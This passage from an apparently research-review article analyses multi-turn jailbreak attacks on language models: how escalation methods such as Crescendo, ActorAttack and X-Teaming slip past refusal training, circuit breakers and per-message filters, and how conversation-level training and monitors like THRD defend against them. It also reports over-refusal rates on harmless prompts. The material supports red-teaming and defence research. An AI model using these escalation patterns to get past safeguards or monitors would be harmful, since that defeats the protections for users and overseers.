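The abstract claims an improvement of up to 17.5 percentage points over the original conversations. That figure comes from the best of three formats on GPT-4o, so it compares three tries with one. Taken separately, the formats did better than the replayed conversation in six of the 12 comparisons and worse in the other six. All three did worse on Llama 3 70B and better on Mistral.

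The single messages were also less likely to draw the worst answers. A reply needed to score only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 to count as a success, a threshold the researchers chose because it best matched human judgments. When they counted only replies that scored 1, the single-message formats succeeded less often than the conversation in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the share of replies that scored 1 was 31.7% for the conversation and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the single-message formats.

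Even so, most of the attacks worked without the conversation and with much less text, an average of 1,096 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 2,732. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a jailbreak needs a long conversation history to weaken the model's refusals.

The comparison favours the single message in some ways. Ha and colleagues judged only the last reply of a replayed conversation, whereas the reply to a single message answered all the questions at once. The replay also could not adapt to GPT-4o's replies. Red teamers had written each message in response to a different model, so some must have made little sense as responses to GPT-4o.

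A bigger limitation is that the experiment began with successful conversations, in which the red teamers had already found wording the target would accept. M2S shows that a successful line of questioning often still works when put into a single message, but not that anyone would have found that line by writing single messages from the start. The dataset also contains no failed conversations, so the experiment can't show whether some of them would have succeeded in another form.

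"Speak Out of Turn" gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. Zhou and colleagues also sent each set of milder questions together in one message, with GPT-4 judging the responses.

| Target model | Original request | Questions in one message | Questions over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 47.6% to 56.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 9.6% | 38.3% to 39.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.6% | 21.7% | 81.0% to 83.1% |
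| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 12.9% | 49.2% to 74.4% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 22.8% to 62.3% |

The ranges in the last column cover both human-written and GPT-4-written questions. On every model, merging the questions removed more than half of the effect.

Selection probably explains much of the disagreement with M2S. Zhou and colleagues tested all 520 requests, including many whose questions had never produced anything harmful, while Ha and colleagues started with attempts that had already survived a long search. The judging also differed. For Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 judged whether a whole text was potentially harmful, and a conversation with several full answers is more likely to meet that standard than one reply. In M2S, the judge scored how well a reply served the harmful purpose. The two papers also used different models and wrote their single messages differently.

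The two papers' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, well-chosen questions were still partly effective when combined into a single message, as Cheng and colleagues' attack had been. In "Speak Out of Turn", the combined questions worked far better than the original request. Both papers also found that how much it helped to spread the questions over several turns depended on the model.

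Some tactics work only in a conversation. Ha and colleagues found that telling a model to continue from its own refusal lost its effect in a single message, where there was no refusal to continue from. But adding irrelevant instructions as a distraction worked better in a single message.

A model's resistance to one form of an attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Ingebretsen described a 2024 study in which some models and safety filters resisted an attack sent as a single message but not the same attack spread over several messages, while others did the reverse. The study covered one attack, but M2S's opposite results on Llama 3 70B and Mistral fit the same pattern. If a conversation were only a way to get more tries, it is hard to see why spreading out the same attack would ever make it fail.

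### Finding a path and following it

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson removed the earliest messages instead of merging them. They took an attack that had reached some level of success and replayed only the attacker's last few messages, word for word, in a new conversation where the target wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest ending that did as well as the full attack.

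If v_j is the judge's score at turn j, and ṽ_{j,k} is the score after replaying only the last k messages up to that turn, the effective horizon is

H = the smallest k for which ṽ_{j,k} ≥ v_j - ε

where ε is a small permitted drop in the score. Dividing H by j gives the share of the attack that was enough to recover the result. In the detective-novel example, the fourth question would fail alone, because it refers to "that theme". If asking about the themes first made it work again, the effective horizon would be two messages and the ratio 0.5.

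The researchers measured this for X-Teaming and for TROJail, an attacker trained with rewards, with at most five turns per attack. The ratio averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 for successful attacks of three or more turns. In a larger test of X-Teaming on 1,500 harmful goals, the 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, or between two and three of the five messages.

Two-turn attacks had higher ratios, 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. The ratio for two turns can only be 0.5 or 1, so these averages mean that the last message would have worked as a single-turn attack in about 54% of the X-Teaming cases and about 64% of the TROJail cases.

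The result also held for attacks that narrowly failed. Among X-Teaming's attacks with a best score of 4 out of 5, the average ratio was 0.73 for those that reached that score at the second turn and 0.53 for those that reached it at the fifth.

It is tempting to read these figures as showing that an attack depends on about half of its messages. The averages cannot establish that, because the target's replies vary and the method stops at the shortest replay that happens to work. Suppose every replay had a 20% chance of success regardless of its length, so that the early messages made no difference at all. Among five-turn attacks for which some replay worked, the average effective horizon would be

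(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.128 + 4 × 0.1024 + 5 × 0.08192) / 0.67232 ≈ 2.6

or a ratio of 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.72 for two-turn attacks. Both are very close to the measured values for X-Teaming. Real replays need not behave like this, and replaying a whole successful attack ought to work more than 20% of the time. But the same averages could come from attacks that need their last two or three messages and from attacks that need only luck with the last one. Replaying every length many times and comparing the success rates would tell them apart. Wei, Lee and Erichson themselves suggest that repeated replays would give a more robust estimate.

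On either reading, the full conversation was often unnecessary once the later messages existed, but the attacker may have needed it to come up with those messages. The patient reader might think of asking about the book's themes only after hearing what each character wanted. Someone who later copied the last two questions would get the ending in half the time, but only because the first reader had already worked out what to ask. Wei, Lee and Erichson make the same distinction and say their measurement does not test whether the removed turns helped the attacker discover the later ones.

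This adds a possibility that the three explanations leave out, which is that an early turn can help by giving the attacker information, even if it has no lasting effect on the target. Such a turn would matter a great deal in an attack that adapts to the replies but hardly at all in a replay. *Not All Turns Matter* removed one earlier turn at a time and kept the final message. Like M2S, it measured only how the turns affected the target, because all three studies began after the attacker's search was over.

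How much history a replay needs probably also depends on how the attack's messages are worded. A message that restates its subject can stand alone, but Crescendo's final messages often refer to text the target wrote earlier, and LLaMA-2 usually refused when just one early turn was left out. The measurements for X-Teaming and TROJail may therefore understate how much of the conversation Crescendo needs.

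## Whether refusal training neglects conversations

Papers on multi-turn attacks often explain their results by saying that refusal training concentrates on single requests. *Transient Turn Injection* (2026) extends this criticism to safety filters, arguing that most judge each prompt and reply in isolation. The explanation combines three claims: that safety training data consist mostly of single requests, that safety benchmarks do too, and that this imbalance is why escalation works. The third could be false even if the first two are true, because a model might learn from single requests to recognise a harmful aim wherever it appears.

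### What is public about the training data

The claim about training data goes back at least to "Speak Out of Turn", in which Zhou and colleagues based it on Meta's report on Llama 2. They qualified it by saying that the longer conversations in safety data stay on one topic, which might help explain why their own loosely related questions worked. It does not explain Crescendo's success well, because Crescendo also stays on one topic.

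Publicly available safety data include both single exchanges and multi-turn conversations. Circuit breakers, a defence explained below, was trained on harmful requests that each had a single reply. Anthropic's red-team collection and the training set that Rahman and colleagues built with X-Teaming contain longer conversations.

Counting turns gives only a rough idea of what a model can learn from a dataset. If the user in a training conversation asks for something harmful in the first message and keeps asking, the model can learn to refuse without learning anything about escalation. To learn about escalation, it needs conversations that begin harmlessly, and the average conversation length doesn't show how many of these the dataset contains.

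The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their safety training data. Even for open models such as Llama, people can download the weights but not the full set of training conversations. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of the examples have several turns, how many of those escalate, or whether the training corrects the model at every turn or only at the last. Single requests plausibly make up most of the data, but for commercial models nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

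The balance may also have changed since 2024. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced safety updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

### Benchmarks before and after Crescendo

Russinovich and colleagues described all current benchmarks as single-turn. That was roughly true of the standard tests at the time, but several multi-turn benchmarks have appeared since.

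| Test set | Year | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 separate requests |
| HarmBench | 2024 | Separate requests, including the 159 used in many comparisons |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 2024 | 537 conversations by human red teamers |
| SafeDialBench | 2025 | Conversations with fixed user messages |
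| MultiBreak | 2026 | 10,389 conversations of two to six turns |
| MT-JailBench | 2026 | Live multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests |

AdvBench and HarmBench are lists of goals, which an attacker can pursue over any number of turns. Most of the multi-turn papers took their goals from these lists. The tests were single-turn because testers usually sent each request once.

Russinovich and colleagues also explained that a multi-turn test set is hard to build because each message in an adaptive attack depends on the target's last reply, so nobody can write the whole conversation in advance. They suggested running their automated attacker as the test instead, and MT-JailBench does something similar with five attacks. The other multi-turn sets in the table replay stored messages, which takes less compute and is easier to repeat. But stored messages can't adapt to the target's replies, so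 a low attack success rate may make a model look safer than it is.

By 2026 the complaint about benchmarks was out of date, but testing only single requests could still hide a serious problem. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that methods using single-turn safety data lost more than 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests.

### Circuit breakers and what they miss

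Circuit breakers are a useful first test of whether single-turn training causes the weakness, because their training data are known. This defence works on a model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token the model reads. A token's representation depends on the text before it, so the same word can have different representations in different conversations.

Zou and colleagues, who developed the defence in 2024, retrained a model to represent harmful replies differently from the original. For each harmful example, the training minimises

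max(0, cos(R, R_cb))

where R is the original model's representation and R_cb is the retrained model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training pushes the new representation away until it is at right angles to the old one. A second part of the training keeps the representations of harmless text as they were. When the retrained model starts a harmful answer, it can break down into gibberish. This is the RR defence that Scale AI's red teamers attacked.

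In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the defence against Crescendo. They ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful goals, each with up to ten turns and ten backtracks. The judge counted 54.2% of attacks on the protected model as successes, compared with 64.2% on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In tests by the defence's developers, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average.

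The two studies used different goals and judges, so the contrast between 54.2% and 3.8% is only approximate. Results varied widely between goals. Circuit breakers cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal, but the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another. These rates would be multiples of 5% if all 20 runs per goal were counted, so the researchers probably left some out. They also found that the automated judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match their definition of success, and they carried out five attacks by hand to study them more closely.

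In that study, the researchers kept the model's final reply fixed and changed the text before it. In the detective-novel example, this would mean placing the same paragraph revealing the forger once after a blunt demand for the ending and once after a long talk about the family. To see how the model represented the reply in each case, they trained a classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on exchanges it had not seen.

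The classifier labelled many more of the reply's tokens as harmful when the reply followed a direct request than when it followed the Crescendo conversation. The harmful share generally fell as the researchers restored more of the conversation, and usually fell most when they restored the second-to-last turn. They suggested that no single message in Crescendo looks harmful enough to move the model out of a "benign" region of its representations, so neither refusal nor the circuit breakers take effect.

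This looks like mismatched generalization, since a defence built on short exchanges failed on conversations. But when the researchers put the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into one user message, the classifier's results barely changed and the attack generally still worked. The number of turns therefore mattered less than the harmless-looking context before the request. Adding longer conversations to the training data would be unlikely to help much unless they contained that kind of context.

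All five attacks had succeeded, so the study can't show whether failed attacks look different inside the model. It also covered only one small model and its protected version. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged that their classifier might be responding to some other difference between short exchanges and Crescendo conversations.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Those results might suggest that escalation hides the harm from the model. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found signs of the opposite. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three models of similar size, using JailbreakBench's matched pairs of harmful and harmless goals. They then calculated a direction in the model's representations:

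v = average for harmful goals - average for harmless goals

A message whose representation lies further along v counts as more harmful. They measured how well this works using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The AUROC rose as the attacks progressed. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation or merging all the turns into one message generally lowered it.

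The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a classifier trained on single exchanges to the model's replies, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's messages and got their best results from directions calculated from multi-turn conversations. A model could represent a conversation that has become harmful differently from a single harmful request, so a detector trained on single requests could miss it.

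Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction separating successful attacks from failed ones. A model may therefore detect harm and still not refuse. In that case, training would have failed to link detection to refusal in conversations, a more specific fault than including too few of them.

The rising AUROC may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers note that later messages in an attack tend to state the harmful aim more openly, so the rise may reflect the attacker's wording more than anything particular to the model. They did not alter the harmfulness signal to see whether refusals changed, so the results are only correlations.

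### The shape of a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, also studied attacks geometrically, but from outside the target. A separate program converted each message into a point in space, so that a conversation became a path. One of their measurements was directness:

directness = D / L

L is the total distance from message to message, and D is the straight-line distance between the first message and the last. A reader who moved steadily from the novel's characters to the will would have a higher directness than one who kept returning to the author's childhood.

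The researchers collected 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and used the paths to predict which attacks succeeded. Their AUROC was 0.991, but almost all of that was due to conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted six or more, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With just the first two turns, it was 0.61.

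Some early signal of success does seem to remain, but its cause is largely unclear. The study compared successful attacks only with failed ones, not with ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show that attacks have a distinctive shape. Its results also show that a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in content, which is a risk in any study that compares conversations of unequal length.

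### Training on single requests can help

A more direct test of the causal claim is to train a model on single requests only and then attack it over several turns. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe answer. If the lack of conversations were the whole problem, no method of training on these pairs should help much.

The standard method, which makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one, barely helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks was 59.9% before training and 58.9% afterwards. TRACE, the researchers' own method, used the same 400 examples and lowered the average to 27.1%. It reduced Crescendo's success rate from 56.0% to 31.3% and X-Teaming's from 91.8% to 34.0%.

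TRACE differs in how much weight it gives each token. For each token in a safe answer, it calculates r_j, which measures how much likelier the token is under the original model than under a copy with its refusal behaviour removed. It then adds credit from the tokens that follow:

G_j = r_j + λG_{j+1}

In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" is a strong sign of refusal and "I" is a weak one. If r is 0.2 for "I", 1 for "cannot" and 0 for "help", and λ is 0.5, then G for "I" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The training therefore puts more weight on the point where the refusal begins. In the unsafe answers, it selects certain tokens and lowers the probability of those tokens and their likely substitutes.

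Passing credit back made a large difference. With λ set to 0, so that each token got credit only for itself, the average success rate was 43.6%. The rate was lowest with λ at 0.5 and rose to 40.3% at 0.9.

The researchers also worked out when training on single requests should carry over to conversations. Suppose training divides the probability of harmful tokens by at least e^Δ on single requests, and that this probability can differ by a factor of up to e^ε between a single request and a conversation with the same aim. Their upper limit on the risk falls if

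Δ > 2ε

provided that the training requests cover at least some of the aims and that the risk doesn't rise elsewhere. Neglecting conversations is then a matter of degree. The more a conversation differs from a direct request, the stronger the training on direct requests has to be.

Part of the improvement could have come from the model refusing more often overall. After TRACE, Llama refused 17.2% of safe test prompts, up from 5.5%. But with a milder setting it refused 12.2%, about the same as a rival method's 11.8%. Multi-turn attacks then succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the rival, and greater general caution can't explain a gap that large.

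Some results in the paper's tables are identical for different models, which looks like a copying error, so its averages over all five models need some caution. Many attacks also still worked despite TRACE, with X-Teaming succeeding 76.7% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B. The experiment rules out the strongest version of the diagnosis, that a model can't learn to resist multi-turn attacks without training on conversations, but it doesn't show that such training is unnecessary.

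### Models that get lost without an attacker

A rival explanation is that models perform worse in conversations generally, and that refusal is one of many abilities affected. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on ordinary tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising. They split each instruction into pieces and revealed no more than one per turn. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the detective novel, then say that the summary is for children, and then that it must fit on a postcard.

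Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it in full at the start. When all the pieces were in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then keep to their first answer.

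Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each task ten times and measured

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile - 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied far more from one run to the next.

A chatbot that forgets it is writing for children might also forget that it was told not to reveal the ending. Greater inconsistency would help an attacker who can retry, since the attack only has to work once. But the attacker also needs the chatbot to follow the conversation well enough to give a competent answer, so losing track of it could also spoil the attack.

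If getting lost were the main reason escalation works, merging the messages should restore refusals much as it restored performance on ordinary tasks. The evidence is mixed. Merging greatly weakened the attack in "Speak Out of Turn" but often made little difference in M2S or in the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that users leave things out and that models, trained to be helpful, fill the gaps with what an average user would want. On this view, the models don't lose any ability. The paper puts the performance loss at about 60% for models of every size, but in Laban and Hayashi's results the models kept roughly 60% of their performance. The explanation still fits escalation well. The average person who asks about a novel's themes isn't trying to extract the ending, so a chatbot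 that treats the user as average will assume a harmless purpose.

The closest link between general decline and refusal comes from medicine. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions and introduced the wrong answers one at a time. In some tests the model had to defend a correct answer. In others every option was wrong, and it had to keep answering "none of the above".

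On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, spreading the options over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 16.4 percentage points and the rate of correctly rejecting every option by 32.4 points. GPT-5.2 showed a wider gap on a set of real clinical cases, with drops of 2.3 and 29.5 points. These models were apparently less able to keep rejecting options than to keep defending an answer.

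The test counted a model as failing if it gave in at any turn, so some of the decline came from extra chances to fail. Those extra chances don't by themselves explain why performance fell more when models had to reject every option. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis differs from refusing a harmful request, but the result shows that a model's ability to say no can weaken over several turns even when no one is attacking it and the subject is unrelated to safety training.

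Declines were also common in other studies, but they varied in size and were not inevitable. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found that models broke previously working code in 40% to 73% of eight-turn tasks. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score on real patients' questions fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though follow-up questions may also be harder. But at least one model in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents, kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

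### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that in a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. The company was responding to concern about vulnerable users, who were not attempting jailbreaks.

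The statement is good evidence that conversations can weaken safety behaviour without an attacker, and it comes from a company that can examine its own models. But it gives no figures and doesn't establish why the safeguards weaken. It also describes much longer conversations than most attacks need. Ozmen and Majumdar's successful Crescendo attacks took 3.3 turns on average, too few for gradual weakening over many messages to be the main cause. Laban and Hayashi found that models could get lost in as few as two turns, so general decline could still contribute to short attacks.

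### One cause or several

The evidence best supports the diagnosis that training on blunt requests often fails to carry over to requests whose harm depends on what came before. This is narrower than the usual diagnosis, and it would account for Crescendo, the Contextual Interaction Attack and ActorAttack, which all lead up to the goal with ordinary questions. It would also explain why some of these conversations still work when put into a single message.

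Husieva and Alvarez found that the harmfulness directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike, while X-Teaming's was closer to perpendicular to both. Rahman and colleagues' repair experiment found the same split: training a model on ActorAttack's conversations protected it against Crescendo but not against X-Teaming. The agreement is suggestive, but both results could reflect a difference in style, because X-Teaming gives the user a character to play.

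Other attacks seem to rely on something else. Red Queen depends heavily on its cover story, and some of GOAT's tactics exploit competing objectives. Scale AI's red teamers sometimes succeeded by simply asking. In their 2026 review, Li and colleagues describe every multi-turn attack with one general loop, in which the attacker sends a message, observes the result and plans the next message, but this only shows that the attacks are similar as search procedures.

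Session splitting is outside the diagnosis altogether, because no single conversation need contain anything that a model should refuse.

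## Defences that read the whole conversation and how current models fare

In February 2024 Zhou and colleagues suggested training models on multi-turn conversations so that the models would learn to refuse harmful requests throughout a dialogue. Several groups have since done this, usually with conversations generated by a single attack. When they also tested the trained model against other attacks, the results helped show whether those attacks exploit the same weakness. An attack that still works may exploit the same weakness, however, if the training was too narrow to fix it.

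### Choosing the turn to refuse

Anyone who trains a model on a harmful conversation has to decide where the model should have refused. Ren and colleagues used a judge to find the first harmful reply in each ActorAttack conversation, then replaced that reply with a refusal. Trained this way, the chatbot that discusses the detective novel would learn to talk about characters and themes as before, but refuse the question whose answer gives away the ending.

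Training Llama-3-8B on 500 such examples lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 78% to 34%, and using 1,680 examples lowered it only to 32%. Ren and colleagues also trained two versions of circuit breakers, the defence that changes how a model represents harmful text. ActorAttack succeeded 28% of the time against the version trained on single requests and 16.5% of the time against the version trained on conversations. Because both versions used the same method, this is fairly direct evidence that including conversations makes safety training more effective. But the training conversations also came from ActorAttack, so the model may have benefited from training on that attack's patterns.

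Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, taught models to be careful earlier. Their attack, MUSE-A, explores many possible conversations about the same harmful request and calculates the risk of each turn as

risk = Q / N

where N is the number of simulated conversations that passed through the turn and Q is the number of those that ended in a jailbreak. If ten conversations included a question about the sister's debts and eight of them went on to reveal the forger, that turn would have a risk of 0.8. When the risk is above a threshold, their training method, MUSE-D, teaches the model to prefer a safer reply at that turn, even if the original reply gave nothing away. *Not All Turns Matter* applied the same idea to its own attack and found that including the risky earlier turns made models more resistant to both multi-turn and single-turn attacks.

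### Which protection carries over

The table lists the results from these papers and from Red Queen Guard, the training set that Jiang and colleagues built from their cover stories. It includes the three Llama-3-8B results that first suggested a split between X-Teaming and the older attacks.

| Source of training conversations | Model | Attack tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
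| ActorAttack | Llama-3-8B | Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| ActorAttack | Llama-3-8B | X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| ActorAttack | Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| ActorAttack | Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 79.2% | 77.4% |
| X-Teaming | Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 21.4% | 18.2% |
| X-Teaming | Llama-3.1-8B | ActorAttack | 44.0% | 18.9% |
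| MUSE-A | Llama-3-8B | MUSE-A | 36.0% | 1.5% |
| MUSE-A | Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| MUSE-A | Llama-3-8B | Chain of Attack | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| MUSE-A | Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-A | 78.5% | 47.5% |
| MUSE-A | Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 14.5% |
| MUSE-A | Qwen2.5-7B | Chain of Attack | 39.0% | 16.5% |
| Red Queen | Llama 3.1 70B | Red Queen | 37.9% | 1.3% |

MUSE-D's protection carried over best. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut ActorAttack's successes by about three quarters, but cut those of MUSE-A, which supplied the training conversations, by only about 40%. A model that had merely memorised MUSE-A's style should have shown the opposite pattern. The two attacks are also similar in design, since both approach the request through related subjects. MUSE-A draws on the idea from linguistics that a word calls up a network of related concepts.

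Yan and colleagues also tested single-turn attacks, which serve as a control. The success rate of CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code, fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 26.0% on Llama-3-8B and from 35.5% to 31.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks in other languages worked as well as before on Qwen2.5-7B, but much less well on Llama-3-8B. The training therefore did not simply make the models refuse everything. It made the escalation attacks Chain of Attack and ActorAttack much less effective, but left a different weakness largely open.

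The results for X-Teaming are less clear. Training Qwen2.5-7B on ActorAttack's conversations barely changed X-Teaming's success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 80.5% before the same training, and Rahman and colleagues give two figures for the rate afterwards, 49.1% in their text and 93.7% in their table. The table marks the 93.7% as coming from their largest budget, with up to 50 plans of ten turns each, but doesn't mark the 80.5% this way. If the 49.1% came from the ordinary budget, the training did protect Llama-3.1-8B against X-Teaming until the attacker got more tries.

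Another of their experiments suggests that the turn budget matters. Against the Llama-3-8B model trained on ActorAttack's conversations, X-Teaming succeeded on 19.5% of a small set of requests with two turns per plan and 92.7% with eight. When a defended model is still vulnerable to X-Teaming, the attacker's persistence may be part of the reason.

XGuard-Train, the X-Teaming researchers' training set, has the same problem. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on part of it, X-Teaming succeeded against the model on 22.6% of requests according to the text and 52.2% according to the table. The researchers used the text's figures to report a 28.3% improvement over ActorAttack's data, which is the relative fall in the two attacks' average success rate, from 29.0% to 20.8%.

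Some of this protection may not require training on conversations. TRACE, which Li and colleagues trained on single requests, weakened both Crescendo and X-Teaming. That result is easier to explain if the two attacks share at least part of a weakness.

### Missing cross-tests

Jiang and colleagues report results only against their own attack, as do Ren and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues and Yan and colleagues each trained models on their own data, but neither group tested those models against Crescendo.

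The missing test matters most for Red Queen Guard, because its results look almost perfect. The researchers took 20 successful attacks for every combination of 40 cover stories and 14 kinds of harm, giving 11,200 training examples. They kept the test examples separate, but all 40 stories had appeared in training. A model could bring the attack's success rate near zero by learning to distrust those stories, and an attacker could then write a new one. The protection also weakened when the researchers mixed in 11,500 examples of general human preferences collected by Anthropic. Red Queen then succeeded on 26.0% of attempts against the 70B model, compared with 1.3% after training on Red Queen Guard alone.

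A defence's design can also suit one particular attack. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*, built a classifier that draws a graph of the people and things mentioned in a conversation and links each message to them, so a question about "the document" would still connect to the will mentioned two turns earlier. They generated their test attacks with ActorAttack, which also works through connected people and things. Crescendo would have been a harder test because it often refers to the chatbot's last reply without naming anything.

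### The cost in harmless requests

Any defence can lower the attack success rate by refusing more often, so the number of harmless requests it refuses matters just as much. XSTest, a common test for such refusals, includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

Rahman and colleagues report a single XSTest error rate that combines refusals of harmless prompts with answers to harmful ones, so readers cannot tell which kind of error changed. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 24.0% to 28.7% after training on ActorAttack's conversations and to 28.0% after training on X-Teaming's. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 34.9% to 36.2% with ActorAttack's data but fell to 27.8% with X-Teaming's.

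The main results for MUSE-D, Red Queen Guard and Ren and colleagues' models cover general ability instead. Ren and colleagues' training lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 77.9% to 73.3% on school mathematics problems and from 58.5% to 52.4% on a programming test. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of data, its mathematics score fell from 70% to 33%. MUSE-D and Red Queen Guard had little effect on most ability scores.

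Those tests can't detect whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, since a chatbot could solve every mathematics problem and still refuse to discuss a detective novel. This is especially a problem for Red Queen Guard, because some people who ask for help really do fear that someone else is planning harm.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) used a fuller set of tests for a defence that acts while the model is running, including Crescendo, ActorAttack, XSTest's harmless prompts and 1,319 more harmless prompts from OR-Bench. But the harmless prompts are all single messages, so a defence that gets stricter with every turn could pass all of them and still break off a long, innocent conversation.

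### Monitors that judge a conversation

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and add a separate monitor that reads the conversation and decides whether to step in. An early example, *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), trained a moderator on human-labelled conversations. The moderator warns the chatbot when it detects a hidden purpose, which reportedly cut attack success by 51.2%.

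Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a monitor that needs no training. At every turn, a language model rates the new message from 1 to 5 for risk, judges whether the conversation so far is heading towards harm, and in doubtful cases judges whether the chatbot's reply might help an attacker later. THRD combines the new rating with the two judgments from the turn before:

F = R + (1 - (R - 1)/4) × √(αh² + βs²)

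R is the new message's rating. The terms h and s stand for the conversation and the last reply, and each is 0 if judged safe and a fixed number if not. The weights α and β set how much each counts. If the fixed number is 2, both weights are 0.5, and both the conversation and the last reply were judged unsafe, the square root equals 2. A mild message rated 2 would then score 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. A message rated 5 gets nothing extra from the history because it is already alarming on its own.

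THRD adds a penalty when the score has not fallen for three turns. Depending on the total, the chatbot answers normally, answers with safety restrictions or refuses. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, which they applied to each turn separately. The table gives attack success on HarmBench requests and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the chatbot refused.

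| Model and defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
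| Llama-3-8B, THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

The single-message defences nearly stopped Tempest, so an attack can take many turns and still contain messages that look suspicious on their own. Tempest therefore does not seem to need a new kind of defence. X-Teaming got past both defences far more often, and only the monitor that followed the conversation reliably stopped it. SAGE made Llama-3-8B refuse almost every harmless prompt that contained alarming words, yet X-Teaming succeeded on 17.5% of requests, presumably because its messages don't sound alarming.

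THRD's own false alarms came mostly from individual words in harmless messages rather than from adding up risk over time. One remedy that Ma and colleagues tried was to make the monitor consider an innocent and a harmful reading before giving its rating. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to weigh two such readings of a whole conversation. (Theirs is one of three unrelated methods from 2026 called TRACE, along with the one by Li and colleagues and the one in *Not All Turns Matter*.)

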